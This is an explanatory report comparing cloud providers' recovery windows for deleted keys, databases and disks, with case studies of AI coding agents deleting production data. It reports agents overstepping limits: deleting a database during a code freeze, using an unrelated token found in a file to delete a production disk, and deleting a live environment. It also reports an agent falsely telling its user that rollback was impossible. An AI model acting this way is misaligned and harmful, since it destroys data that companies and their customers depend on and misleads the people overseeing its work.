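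A company that doesn't need crypto-shredding can avoid much of this risk by letting the provider manage its keys, since AWS doesn't let customers delete the keys it manages. If the web shop did this, its agent could still delete `shop-db`, but it could not make the manual snapshot unreadable by deleting the key. A company that does need crypto-shredding can limit the damage from an accidental deletion by using a separate key for each set of data.

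## How long does each service allow for undoing a deletion?

The web shop's engineer could still rescue `shop-key` because AWS waits before it deletes a key. How long a service waits depends on the cloud provider, the service and sometimes the delete request itself, and some services delete immediately. The tables below compare these recovery windows, starting with keys and secrets. A secret is a password, token or similar value that programs fetch from a dedicated store.

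### Keys and secrets

| | Default window | Range | On by default? | Who can end it early | Who can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS key | 30 days | 7–30 days | Always on | Nobody | The customer |
| AWS payment key | 7 days | 3–180 days | Always on | Nobody | The customer |
| Google Cloud key version | 30 days | 24 hours–120 days | Always on | Nobody | The customer |
| Azure key or secret | 90 days | 7–90 days | Yes, for new vaults | Anyone with permission to purge, unless purge protection is on | The customer |
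| AWS secret | 30 days | 7–30 days | Yes | Anyone who can delete the secret | The customer |
| Google Cloud secret version | None | 1–1,000 days | No | Anyone who can delete the whole secret | An administrator of the secret |

On AWS, whoever requests a key's deletion also chooses the waiting period, so an agent can choose seven days instead of 30. AWS sometimes takes up to 24 hours longer than the chosen period, and `DescribeKey` returns the actual deletion date.

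Google Cloud and Azure set the waiting period before anyone requests a deletion, so the requester can't choose it. Google Cloud fixes the period when the customer creates the key, and nobody can change it afterwards. If an agent creates a key with a one-day wait for testing, every later version of that key also has a one-day wait. Azure fixes the period when the customer creates the vault that holds the keys.

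Azure has the longest default recovery window for keys, but a second request, called a purge, can end it immediately. According to Microsoft, generally only the subscription's owner or someone with the Key Vault Purge Operator role can purge a vault. Many engineers work with owner permissions, and so do their agents. Purge protection rejects purges until the window ends. Microsoft says nobody, including its own staff, can turn it off or override it once a customer has turned it on.

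Purge protection is optional, but some services require it. Since April 2022, Azure SQL has required it on any vault that supplies a customer-managed key, as Microsoft announced that year. Azure SQL checks this only when someone configures the key, so a database server set up before April 2022 may still depend on a key that an agent could purge.

Secrets have weaker protection. In AWS's secret store, the option `--force-delete-without-recovery` deletes a secret with no recovery window, and according to AWS's *delete-secret*, a forced deletion requires the same permission as an ordinary one. Google Cloud destroys a secret version immediately unless an administrator has set a delay, according to Google Cloud's *Delay destruction of secret versions*. Losing a secret is often only a nuisance, because an engineer can reset a database password or ask a supplier for a new token, but losing the passphrase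 that encrypts the company's backups is much worse.

Rules also vary within one provider. AWS has a separate service for the keys that banks and shops use to process card payments. By default, this service waits seven days before deleting a key, and deleting a key's primary copy also deletes the copies in other regions, according to AWS's *Deleting keys*. But AWS won't delete the primary copy of an ordinary multi-Region key until its replicas are gone. An agent that knows the rules for one AWS key service could therefore be badly wrong about the other.

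### Databases and their backups

| | Default window | Range | On by default? | Who can end it early | Who can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon RDS automated backups | 7 days or 1 day | 0–35 days | No, the delete request must ask to keep them | Anyone who can delete backups | The customer |
| Amazon RDS final snapshot | No expiry | – | Yes, unless the request skips it | Anyone who can delete snapshots | The customer |
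| Cloud SQL final backup | 30 days | 1 day–10 years | No | Anyone who can delete backups, unless the customer enforces retention | The customer |
| Azure SQL database | 7 days | 1–35 days | Always on | Anyone who can delete its server | The customer |
| Azure SQL server (preview) | 7 days if over two years old, otherwise none | 0–7 days | Only for older servers | Anyone who can restore it and delete it again | The customer |

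Amazon RDS keeps automated backups for a default period that depends on how the database was created. AWS's *Backup retention period* gives seven days for a database created in the web console and one day for one created through the API or the command line. Terraform's default, as described earlier, is zero. The interfaces that agents normally use therefore give a database the least protection by default.

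A customer who keeps the automated backups can restore from them until they expire on their usual schedule. A final snapshot never expires, so AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly suggests taking one as well. However, an agent deleting a failed database can't take one, because AWS accepts the delete request only if it skips the final snapshot. AWS tells customers to contact support immediately as a last resort, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days".

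Cloud SQL can keep a final backup for up to a year, or up to ten years if the customer pays for enhanced backups. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview*, automated backups kept after a deletion disappear one per day, while ordinary on-demand backups stay until someone deletes them or the project.

Azure SQL is the only one of the three that keeps a deleted database's backups by default. It also takes a final backup of recent changes before the deletion. But the customer can restore the database only to its original server. An Azure SQL server is a named group of databases rather than a physical machine, and it looks empty once its databases are gone. Microsoft warns that deleting a server also deletes every database on it, leaving only long-term backups if the customer has set them up.

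Microsoft has begun to relax this rule. The *Restore-AzSqlServer* command, a preview feature, restores a deleted server within its recovery window. According to Microsoft, servers more than two years old get a seven-day window automatically, but newer ones get none until someone turns the feature on. A server that an agent created recently is therefore likely to be unprotected.

Other Azure databases have short recovery windows. Azure keeps the backup of a deleted PostgreSQL server for five days, and Microsoft's *Restore a deleted server in Azure Database for PostgreSQL flexible server* says a restore often succeeds but isn't guaranteed. Cosmos DB, a database service for very large applications, has a soft delete feature in preview. Its default retention period is one day, which would run out over the weekend if an agent deleted a database on a Friday evening. Microsoft's *Soft delete for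 Azure Cosmos DB (preview)* says an authorised user can purge the database sooner.

### Disks, snapshots, files and whole accounts

| | Default window | Range | On by default? | Who can end it early | Who can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS disk | None | 1–7 days | No | Nobody directly | The customer |
| AWS snapshot | None | 1–365 days | No | Nobody directly | The customer |
| Google Cloud or Azure disk | None | – | – | – | Nobody, without a snapshot or backup |
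| File in Amazon S3 | None | As long as the old version exists | No | Anyone who can delete old versions | The customer |
| Google Cloud file or bucket | 7 days | 7–90 days | Yes | Nobody | The customer |
| Azure blob | 7 days in the portal | 1–365 days | Only for accounts created in the portal | Anyone who can delete its container or account | The customer |
| Azure file share | 7 days | 1–365 days | Yes, for new accounts | Anyone who can delete its account | The customer |

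Deleted AWS disks and snapshots can be recovered for a limited time only if a Recycle Bin retention rule covers them, and customers need separate rules for each region. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* lists only two ways for a resource to leave the bin, being restored or reaching the end of its retention period. There is no purge command, but an agent could still delete a snapshot permanently by restoring it, removing the rule and deleting it again.

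The evidence about disks on the other two providers is less official. Amarillo (2020), in *recover vm deleted by accident*, asked on a Google forum about a deleted virtual machine, and a support employee answered that nobody could restore the machine or its disk without a snapshot. Davenport (2025), in *If a managed disk is deleted using terraform*, asked a similar question about a disk on Microsoft's forum, and a volunteer's answer was much the same.

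When a customer deletes a disk, Google Cloud also deletes its "instant" snapshots but keeps standard and archive ones. Google Cloud is also testing a recycle bin for standard snapshots, which an administrator sets up for a project or an organisation, according to *gcloud beta compute snapshot-recycle-bin-policy update*. Azure's separate backup service keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default, and customers can extend that to 180 days.

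Azure's recovery window for individual files is fairly hard to cut short once it has started. According to Microsoft, trying to delete a soft-deleted file again doesn't change its expiry date, and turning soft delete off doesn't affect files already deleted. Turning it off also doesn't affect file shares (network folders) that are already deleted, according to Microsoft's *Azure file share soft delete*.

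Whole accounts can also be restored for a limited time. The limit has long been 90 days for a closed AWS account, 30 days for a deleted Google Cloud project and up to 90 days for a cancelled Azure subscription, though these figures may have changed. Restoring an account may not restore everything in it. For example, a Google Cloud project may come back without the files in its buckets.

### How a delayed delete works

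A delayed delete needs a program that can wait for days without losing track of what it is waiting for. Railway uses Temporal, a tool that records each step of a long-running job so that the job survives crashes and restarts. Abdelwahab published simplified code for the deletion of a disk, which works as follows:

1. The server checks that the sender may change this environment. If the change is destructive, the sender must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication, if they have set it up.
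2. The server starts a job whose ID comes from the disk's own ID, so a later message about that disk can find the job.
3. The job sets the deletion time 48 hours ahead, emails the administrators and waits. A cancellation restores the disk. Otherwise a second job destroys it.

The weak point is a condition just before step 2, which makes the code delete the disk immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay or the record of who made the change is missing. Any new code that calls this function will therefore skip the delay unless its programmer remembers to request one. It would be safer to delay deletion by default and skip the delay only when explicitly instructed.

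Railway handles errors more cautiously. If the waiting job fails, Railway clears the deletion time, which keeps the disk, and reports the fault. The published code does the same if the destruction itself fails, so a disk might still be listed as live after its contents are gone. The production code may handle this case separately.

Another design choice is whether the resource keeps working during the wait. AWS and Google Cloud disable a key as soon as someone schedules its deletion, and AWS's secret store won't return a secret that is waiting to be deleted. If the deletion was a mistake, this causes an outage, but engineers can notice the outage while they can still cancel the deletion. They would have no reason to check a resource that worked normally until the last day.

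### How recovery windows fail

Purging is the simplest way to lose the recovery window, and Terraform purges deleted Azure key vaults by default. An agent may also purge to get past an error. AWS doesn't allow a deleted secret's name to be reused in its console until the window ends, and it says to use forced deletion to delete a secret immediately. An agent whose script fails because the name is taken will quickly find that advice. Following it would clear the error but permanently destroy the old secret, which production might still need.

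Where there is no purge command, ordinary commands can have the same effect. To delete an Azure SQL server permanently before its recovery window ends, Microsoft instructs users to restore it, set its window to zero days and delete it again. On Google Cloud, the delay on destroying a secret version doesn't apply if someone deletes the whole secret or if the secret reaches an expiry date set earlier. Users who can only destroy versions have to wait out the delay, but those who can delete the whole secret can bypass it by accident.

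A service may also offer a recovery window in one interface but not in another. AWS allows forced deletion of secrets only through its command line and programming tools, so a person using the console always gets at least seven days to undo a deletion. Railway's API deleted disks immediately until the incident in April 2026, although its dashboard gave customers 48 hours. An engineer who has used only the web interface can easily assume that an agent's deletions are also recoverable.

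Restoring a deleted disk sometimes fails even within the recovery period. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, an anonymous Railway customer reports deleting a development database's disk by mistake in July 2026. The customer tried to attach the disk to a running service. The command reported success and the disk's status was "Ready", but nobody could read the files, and detaching the disk had no effect. The data was already gone when Railway's automated support replied that a disk is frozen during the 48 hours and must be recovered through a link in the email to administrators.

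The customer had acted in time and used a reasonable command, but it was the wrong one. An agent would probably have tried the same command and might have stopped there, because the command reported success. An agent that can't read the administrators' email can't undo its own deletion on Railway unless it asks someone for the link.

A system can also remain broken after a successful restore. Recovering a deleted Azure key vault doesn't restore the permissions that let other services use its keys, so a database may still be unable to reach its key. A restored Azure SQL server lacks its firewall rules, its identity and its link to any customer-managed key, and the customer has to restore each database separately.

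Re-creating a deleted Azure SQL server may prevent its recovery. Molankal (2022), in *Deleted SQL Server*, asked whether anyone could restore one. A volunteer moderator answered that Microsoft's support staff could do so for up to five days, but that creating a server with the same name in the same subscription would release the old one immediately. The new preview feature may have changed this, but customers without it should avoid reusing the name.

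### The deadline for a whole system

A working system needs several parts, and each has its own window. The engineer can wait for the last surviving copy of any one part, but has to act before the first part runs out of copies. If w(c) is the time left to restore copy c, the deadline for the system is:

Deadline = min over needed parts of ( max over that part's copies of w(c) )

Suppose the web shop runs `shop-db` on Amazon RDS and keeps its automated backups for 35 days, the longest AWS allows. The agent deletes the database but retains the backups. On the same day, it schedules `shop-key`, which encrypts them, for deletion after seven days. The deadline for undoing the deletion is then seven days, because nobody can read the backups once the key is gone. The shop would still pay to store them for the other 28 days.

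A copy is usable only while both it and its key exist, so more copies under the same key don't extend the deadline. The engineer's manual snapshot never expires, but it uses the same key as the backups, so the deadline is still seven days. A copy under another key can extend it. If the shop also has an export under a second key, and will keep both for 90 days, the deadline becomes max(min(35, 7), 90) = 90 days. The export may be older than the backups, so the shop could still lose recent orders by waiting.

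The recovery windows may start on different days, so the calculation should use dates. If the agent schedules the key for deletion on a Monday with a seven-day wait and deletes the database that Friday, only three days remain to cancel the key's deletion. The calculation should leave out parts that an engineer can recreate, such as a web server or a database password. A window that only the provider's staff can use should count as zero, since neither AWS nor Google Cloud promises that such a recovery will work.

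### The chance of noticing in time

A seven-day window is long enough for a live database, because customers complain within minutes. It is much less useful for a key that protects only old backups, because nothing uses the key until somebody tries to restore one.

Suppose a company tests its restores every T days and the tests are the only thing that uses the key. An agent schedules the key for deletion at a random moment, with a window of W days. The next test is then equally likely to fall at any time in the following T days. The company discovers the mistake if the test comes within the first W of them, so the probability is:

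P(noticed in time) = min(1, W/T)

| Recovery window | Test every week | Test every 30 days | Test every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (Google Cloud's minimum) | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| 7 days (AWS's and Azure's minimum) | 100% | 23% | 8% |
| 30 days (AWS's and Google Cloud's default) | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 90 days (Azure's default) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With quarterly tests, a company has a one-in-three chance of noticing a deletion within AWS's default window, and about a one-in-13 chance if the agent chose the shortest window. Only Azure's default window is long enough to guarantee that a test falls within it, and only if nobody purges the key. With a shorter window, the company has to test at least once per window to be sure of noticing in time.

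These figures are slightly too high because people need time to respond. If it takes r days to find the cause and cancel the deletion, W − r replaces W. If responding takes two days, the chance for a seven-day window and quarterly tests falls from 8% to under 6%.

The assumption that the agent deletes keys at a random moment also matters. An agent that deletes keys just after a successful test does so at the worst time, because the next test is a quarter away. An agent that deletes only keys unused for 60 days does better, because the next quarterly test is then at most 30 days away. A 30-day window would always include that test, and a seven-day window would include it about 23% of the time.

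The right alert can make most of this unnecessary. AWS lets customers set an alarm that goes off when something tries to use a key that is waiting for deletion. For a backup key, that alarm won't go off until the next restore test, so the chance that it goes off in time is the same as in the table. AWS also logs the request that schedules the deletion. An alert on that log entry reaches the engineers within minutes, even if the key is rarely used, which leaves them nearly the whole window to decide whether the deletion was a mistake.

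### Why the windows differ

Storage cost explains some of the differences. A deleted disk takes up as much space as a live one, and AWS charges the normal rate for snapshots in the Recycle Bin, according to its *Recover deleted Amazon EBS snapshots and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin*. Disks cost more to keep than snapshots, which is probably why AWS holds deleted disks for a week at most and snapshots for up to a year. Cost can't explain the short windows for keys, because a key takes up a few dozen bytes and a provider could keep it for a year for practically nothing.

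The need to erase data is a better explanation for keys. Companies sometimes destroy a key to make data unreadable because they have promised a client they would, or because the law requires it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right in certain cases to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". A long window that nobody can end early would make these obligations harder to meet, because the data remains recoverable until the key is gone. That may be why purge protection is optional on Azure, and why Google Cloud lets customers choose a wait as short as a day.

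A soft-deleted resource often keeps its name so that the customer can restore it, which blocks any script that deletes a resource and recreates it under the same name. AWS (2018) introduced forced deletion of secrets to make such automated jobs easier. Cloud SQL once reserved a deleted database's name for a week. In *Why cannot we reuse CloudSQL instance name until a week after deletion?*, a 2020 thread on a Google forum, a user complained that this forced them to number their databases when testing with Terraform. Google Cloud now frees the name immediately.

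Both changes were reasonable when the automation was a fixed script that an engineer had written and tested. The recovery window matters more when an agent decides what to delete. Adding a random suffix to each new resource's name avoids the clash that made the window inconvenient for scripts, and keeps the window in place.

### Leftover data after the window closes

Deleted data often still exists after its recovery period ends, so an agent that sees it may think it is still recoverable. AWS's tools can still list a disk in the Recycle Bin after that period, but AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* states that customers can no longer restore it. AWS's secret store deletes expired secrets as a low-priority background task with no guaranteed finishing time, so a secret may exist for hours after its recovery period ends.

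The provider keeps this leftover data for its own convenience. The clean-up cycles and backup schedule that Google Cloud describes, for example, don't account for customers who want data back. A provider can finish its clean-up sooner than usual without breaking any commitment. The deadline to track is the date the service returns when it accepts the delete request, such as the `DeletionDate` on an AWS secret. An agent should report that date to someone as soon as it has deleted anything.

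## What have AI agents deleted from cloud systems, and how was it recovered?

Since July 2025, AI agents have deleted production databases at several companies, and the data was recovered in most of the public cases. In the two best-documented cases, the customer lost its recent backups along with the database, and recovered the data only because the cloud provider still held a copy that the customer could not see.

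### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform ran on AWS and held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes how Claude Code deleted the platform on the night of 26 February 2026. He later gave a second account in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

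Grigorev was moving another project's website to AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he wanted it to share the course platform's private network and Terraform setup. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it. The platform's development and production databases already shared one state file, so a single `terraform destroy` could delete everything that file tracked.

The deletion then took five steps:

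1. Grigorev had a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of existing resources and planned to create about a hundred, where he expected five or six.
2. He was running Claude without permission checks, so it had already started the apply. He stopped it, but some duplicate resources now existed.
3. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool, and to leave production alone.
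4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed Claude to the archive for comparison. Claude unpacked it, which replaced the new state file with the one that listed production. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude had trouble deleting some resources individually and proposed `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev let it go ahead.

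Claude's argument for the last step would have been sound before the state file changed. After that change, the command deleted the database, the network, the cluster that ran the application, and the load balancers that distributed its traffic. Grigorev found out when the course website stopped loading.

He stayed calm at first because AWS made a backup at 2 a.m. every night. But the console showed no snapshots, and although AWS's event log still listed the latest backup, he couldn't open it. AWS support told him that the request was to delete everything, which fits the Terraform plugin's default of deleting automated backups along with the database.

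Grigorev couldn't report a technical fault under his AWS support plan, so he upgraded it, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his console. After a call of up to an hour, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. The snapshot appeared in Grigorev's account 24 hours after the deletion, and he built a new database from it. The recovered table of students' answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

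If AWS restored the 2 a.m. backup, anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would be missing, but Grigorev reports no such gap. He had already begun planning how to continue the current course without the data, and he expected the loss for older courses to be permanent. He was right not to count on recovery, since according to AWS's manual it is possible within six days but not guaranteed.

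While he waited, Grigorev had set up an empty database to prepare for the restore. He later had to delete it, and could have deleted the real one by mistake.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, deleted the company's production database. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane says was Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

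The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a disk at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete disks. The agent sent one request, which deleted the production disk within nine seconds, by Crane's count.

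Railway's manual stated that wiping a disk also deletes its backups, so Crane concluded that PocketOS had lost its data and its backups. He restored the newest usable copy, which was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from card payments, calendars and emails. Some new customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

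Railway later recovered the rest. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had also deleted the records that pointed to the backups, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who haven't set up their own. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

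It is unclear whether Railway used its ordinary backups or its disaster backups. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team had restored PocketOS's backups and that Railway keeps both kinds. The difference matters to other customers. If the ordinary backups survived, the manual's warning was overstated. If only the disaster backups survived, recovery depended on staff being willing to use copies that Railway keeps for events such as the loss of a data centre.

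Crane also complains that every Railway token has full power over the account. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but he concedes that the token page didn't make this option obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

### When the deletion happened and how long recovery took

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote in a post on Saturday 25 April that it happened "yesterday afternoon", one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, also gives 24 April as the date. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

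Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, according to Leib. Tom's Hardware shows the message dated Monday, probably because of a time difference.

The recovery took about two days, counted from the deletion. Crane and Cooper both describe a recovery within 30 minutes, but they count from when the two men were in contact. Crane had publicly tagged Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes Cooper replying that such a deletion shouldn't be possible. More than 30 hours later, Crane still had no answer on whether Railway could recover anything.

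### One request, two rules

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a disk deletion made in its dashboard, but no such period for deletions made through its API. Cooper and Abdelwahab both call the API route a legacy endpoint, an old one that Railway had not updated. Railway's staff knew about the difference before the agent used that endpoint. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted a production disk with the same request. Two disks attached at the same location had stopped the database from starting, and the customer deleted the wrong one while trying to fix the fault.

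In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, the customer asked whether Railway had any copy from its own infrastructure, even a low-level one. An employee said the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer wrote "I deleted" and mentioned no agent, so there is no reason to count this as an agent's mistake.

If Railway keeps offsite copies for every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, it may well have had one of this disk. Nothing in the thread shows that anyone looked for it. The thread has one reply from staff, and Railway's software closed it for inactivity. Crane's post, by contrast, had more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday. The two disks may have differed in a way that affected recovery, but a customer reading both cases could reasonably conclude that publicity helps in getting data back.

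A reply to another customer, sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirmed that Railway had closed the gap within days of Crane's post. Railway also began delaying deletion of the backups themselves.

### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

Replit hosts software that its AI agent builds from users' descriptions. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it out in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing.

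The agent then told Lemkin that Replit could not roll the database back. According to one of Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent said it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to NDTV, Masad said Replit already had backups that a user could restore with one click. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

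The agent's false claim that the data was gone could have done more harm than the deletion. A user who believes such a claim may start rebuilding, which can block recovery on some services, such as Azure's. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim had he known what he later learned. After any deletion, the person in charge should check the service's own recovery page before accepting an agent's claim that the data is gone.

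### Amazon's Kiro

Amazon's agent, Kiro, was involved in an AWS outage in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers let Kiro fix a problem and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour outage interrupted the service that shows customers their AWS costs. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such a change.

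Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role that gave the engineer too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the outage affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect storage or databases, and led to no customer enquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

Amazon explained why Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did so, and did not dispute the newspaper's account of that part. Both explanations can be true. An engineer with too much access could have deleted the environment by hand, but most engineers would first look for a smaller repair to a live service.

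The two sides also dispute whether there was another outage. Employees told the Financial Times that an earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon initially told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier fault affected only an internal system.

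Neither Amazon nor the newspaper reports any lost data. The same plan applied to the DataTalks.Club database would have produced an empty one.

### Later cases and a permanent loss

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The headline of Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, quotes the agent's message, which translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The database appears to have run on Supabase, a hosting service. Backups saved only part of the data, so this is the clearest public case of an agent permanently destroying some of a company's hosted data.

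Other agents have deleted files from people's own computers, where a cloud copy can make recovery possible. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that he recovered them because Dropbox, an online storage service, had kept earlier versions that Claude could not access. Cross also describes a case from September in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows folder link led from the copy to the real files.

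Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent wiped a finished television season from a production server, possibly a larger loss. The server may not have been in the cloud.

### What survived, and who restored it

The table also includes the deletion at HelixML described earlier.

| Case | What the agent deleted | What survived | Who restored it | Time taken | Permanent loss |
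|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Earlier versions in Replit's rollback system | The customer | Not reported | None reported |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | An environment behind AWS's cost service | Not disclosed | Amazon | 13 hours | None reported |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Database, backups, network and cluster | A snapshot that only AWS could see | AWS, then the customer | 24 hours | None reported |
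| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production disk and the records of its backups | Backups held by Railway, plus a copy three months old | Railway | About two days | None, according to Railway |
| HelixML, 2026 | Build and test system | Passwords that colleagues still had | The customer | Half a flight | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Production database | Incomplete backups | Not reported | Not reported | Part of the data |
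| William Baude, November 2026 | Syllabus and lecture notes | Earlier versions in Dropbox | The customer | Not reported | None reported |

Several of these agents had reasonable plans but caused damage because they were wrong about which parts of the system were disposable. Claude was trying to remove duplicates at DataTalks.Club, the PocketOS agent was working on staging, and Claude Opus 5 mistook its target for a test database. Replit's agent is different, because Lemkin had forbidden it to change anything.

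Railway recovered PocketOS's data within half an hour once the right people were in contact, but that followed a delay of nearly two days. At DataTalks.Club, AWS confirmed within about an hour and a half that a snapshot existed, then took most of a day to make it available. A company planning for this kind of recovery should therefore find out in advance how to reach someone at the provider who can authorise it, and whether its support plan allows it to make the request.

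The entries for permanent loss are the least reliable part of the table. "None reported" often means only that the owner said the system was working again. Grigorev counted the rows in one database table after the restore, which is more checking than most of these accounts describe. But without a count from before the deletion to compare it with, the row count could not show whether a day of data was missing.

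### Encryption keys

None of these accounts describes an agent destroying an encryption key, and *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a survey of several thousand public reports, mentions no such case. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. If the key protected only old backups, the company might not discover the loss for months, and might not trace it to an agent. A company that notices before the deletion takes effect can cancel it and has little to publish.

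The known cases could easily have included an encryption key. If Grigorev had encrypted his database with a customer-managed key and listed that key in the same state file, `terraform destroy` would have scheduled the key for deletion, and he would have needed it to read the snapshot that AWS found. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, so he could still have cancelled the deletion when the snapshot appeared a day later, if he had thought to check. On Azure, Terraform's plugin purges keys by default as it deletes them, so the snapshot would have been unreadable unless he had a separate backup of the key.

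### Counting cases without counting safe operations

Halamish and Tokarev, of the data security company Cyera, report the largest count of such incidents among these sources. They collected 7,246 public records, dated from September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved an AI system causing harm without an outside attacker. They put 65 incidents in a category for deletion and the destruction of code.

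Cyera has a commercial interest in a high number. Two months after the survey, it was promoting Agent Guardian, a product for this problem, in a series of posts that includes *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). The survey's categories are loose. Its three main groups add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither total. Its examples of harm to businesses include a user's wiped Windows drive and an unwanted transfer between one person's cryptocurrency wallets. The 65 deletions include local files and code history as well as cloud resources, so they are not a count of cloud deletions.

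Even a perfect list of accidents could not show how often agents make them. That would require the number of deletions agents carry out safely, which nobody publishes. If agents made N deletions in the period and the public heard about a fraction f of the harmful ones, then

harmful deletions per deletion = 65 / (f × N)

The estimated rate of harmful deletions depends heavily on two unknowns, the total number of deletions and the share of accidents reported. If there were ten million deletions and 1% of accidents were reported, about one deletion in 1,500 was harmful. If there were ten billion deletions and half of accidents were reported, the rate was one in 77 million. These inputs are illustrative, but the public record cannot rule out either scenario.

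The same gap makes trends and comparisons hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from that December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if each agent were becoming safer. Claude appears in most of the cases above, but this doesn't show that it is more prone to deleting things than other models, because there are no figures for how many people give each model access to production systems.

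### Which cases become public

Incidents with large losses or strange details get more attention than a test bucket that an agent deletes and restores in five minutes, so published cases probably make recovery look harder than it usually is. Companies also have reasons to hide their worst losses, particularly if customers' data is involved, which makes recovery look easier. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that incidents involving data loss are significantly underreported, which is plausible, though they sell protection against such incidents.

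The people who do publish accounts also have their own interests. Crane was still waiting for his data when he wrote his, and he had already contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab's account of the same deletion also recommends Railway's own tools for agents. Amazon sells Kiro. Grigorev's account is unusually credible because it is mostly about his own mistakes, and he told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude.

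Early reports of data loss also persist after they are corrected. The OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which is labelled as an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery. Halamish and Tokarev likewise wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data, a month after Crane and Railway had both announced its recovery. Their survey got the outcome of this famous case wrong, so its accounts of less famous cases deserve some caution. The AI Incident Database does mention that Railway helped to recover the data.

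### An agent's account of its own mistake

Several of these incidents became famous because the agent admitted fault in writing. When Crane asked his agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

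The confession is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, though Crane presents it as proof of what went wrong. When asked why it did something, a language model produces a plausible answer from the conversation, which by then includes the deletion and the user's angry messages. The answer may match whatever led to the command, or it may only resemble what a careless person would write afterwards. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the database could be rolled back, which Lemkin could test, so its report of panic deserves even less trust because nobody could test it.

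Parts of an agent's confession can still be useful as leads. Crane's agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the disk was shared between environments. An investigator can compare this account with the commands the agent ran. If none of them looked up which environment the disk belonged to, the claim that it didn't check is true, whatever the reason.

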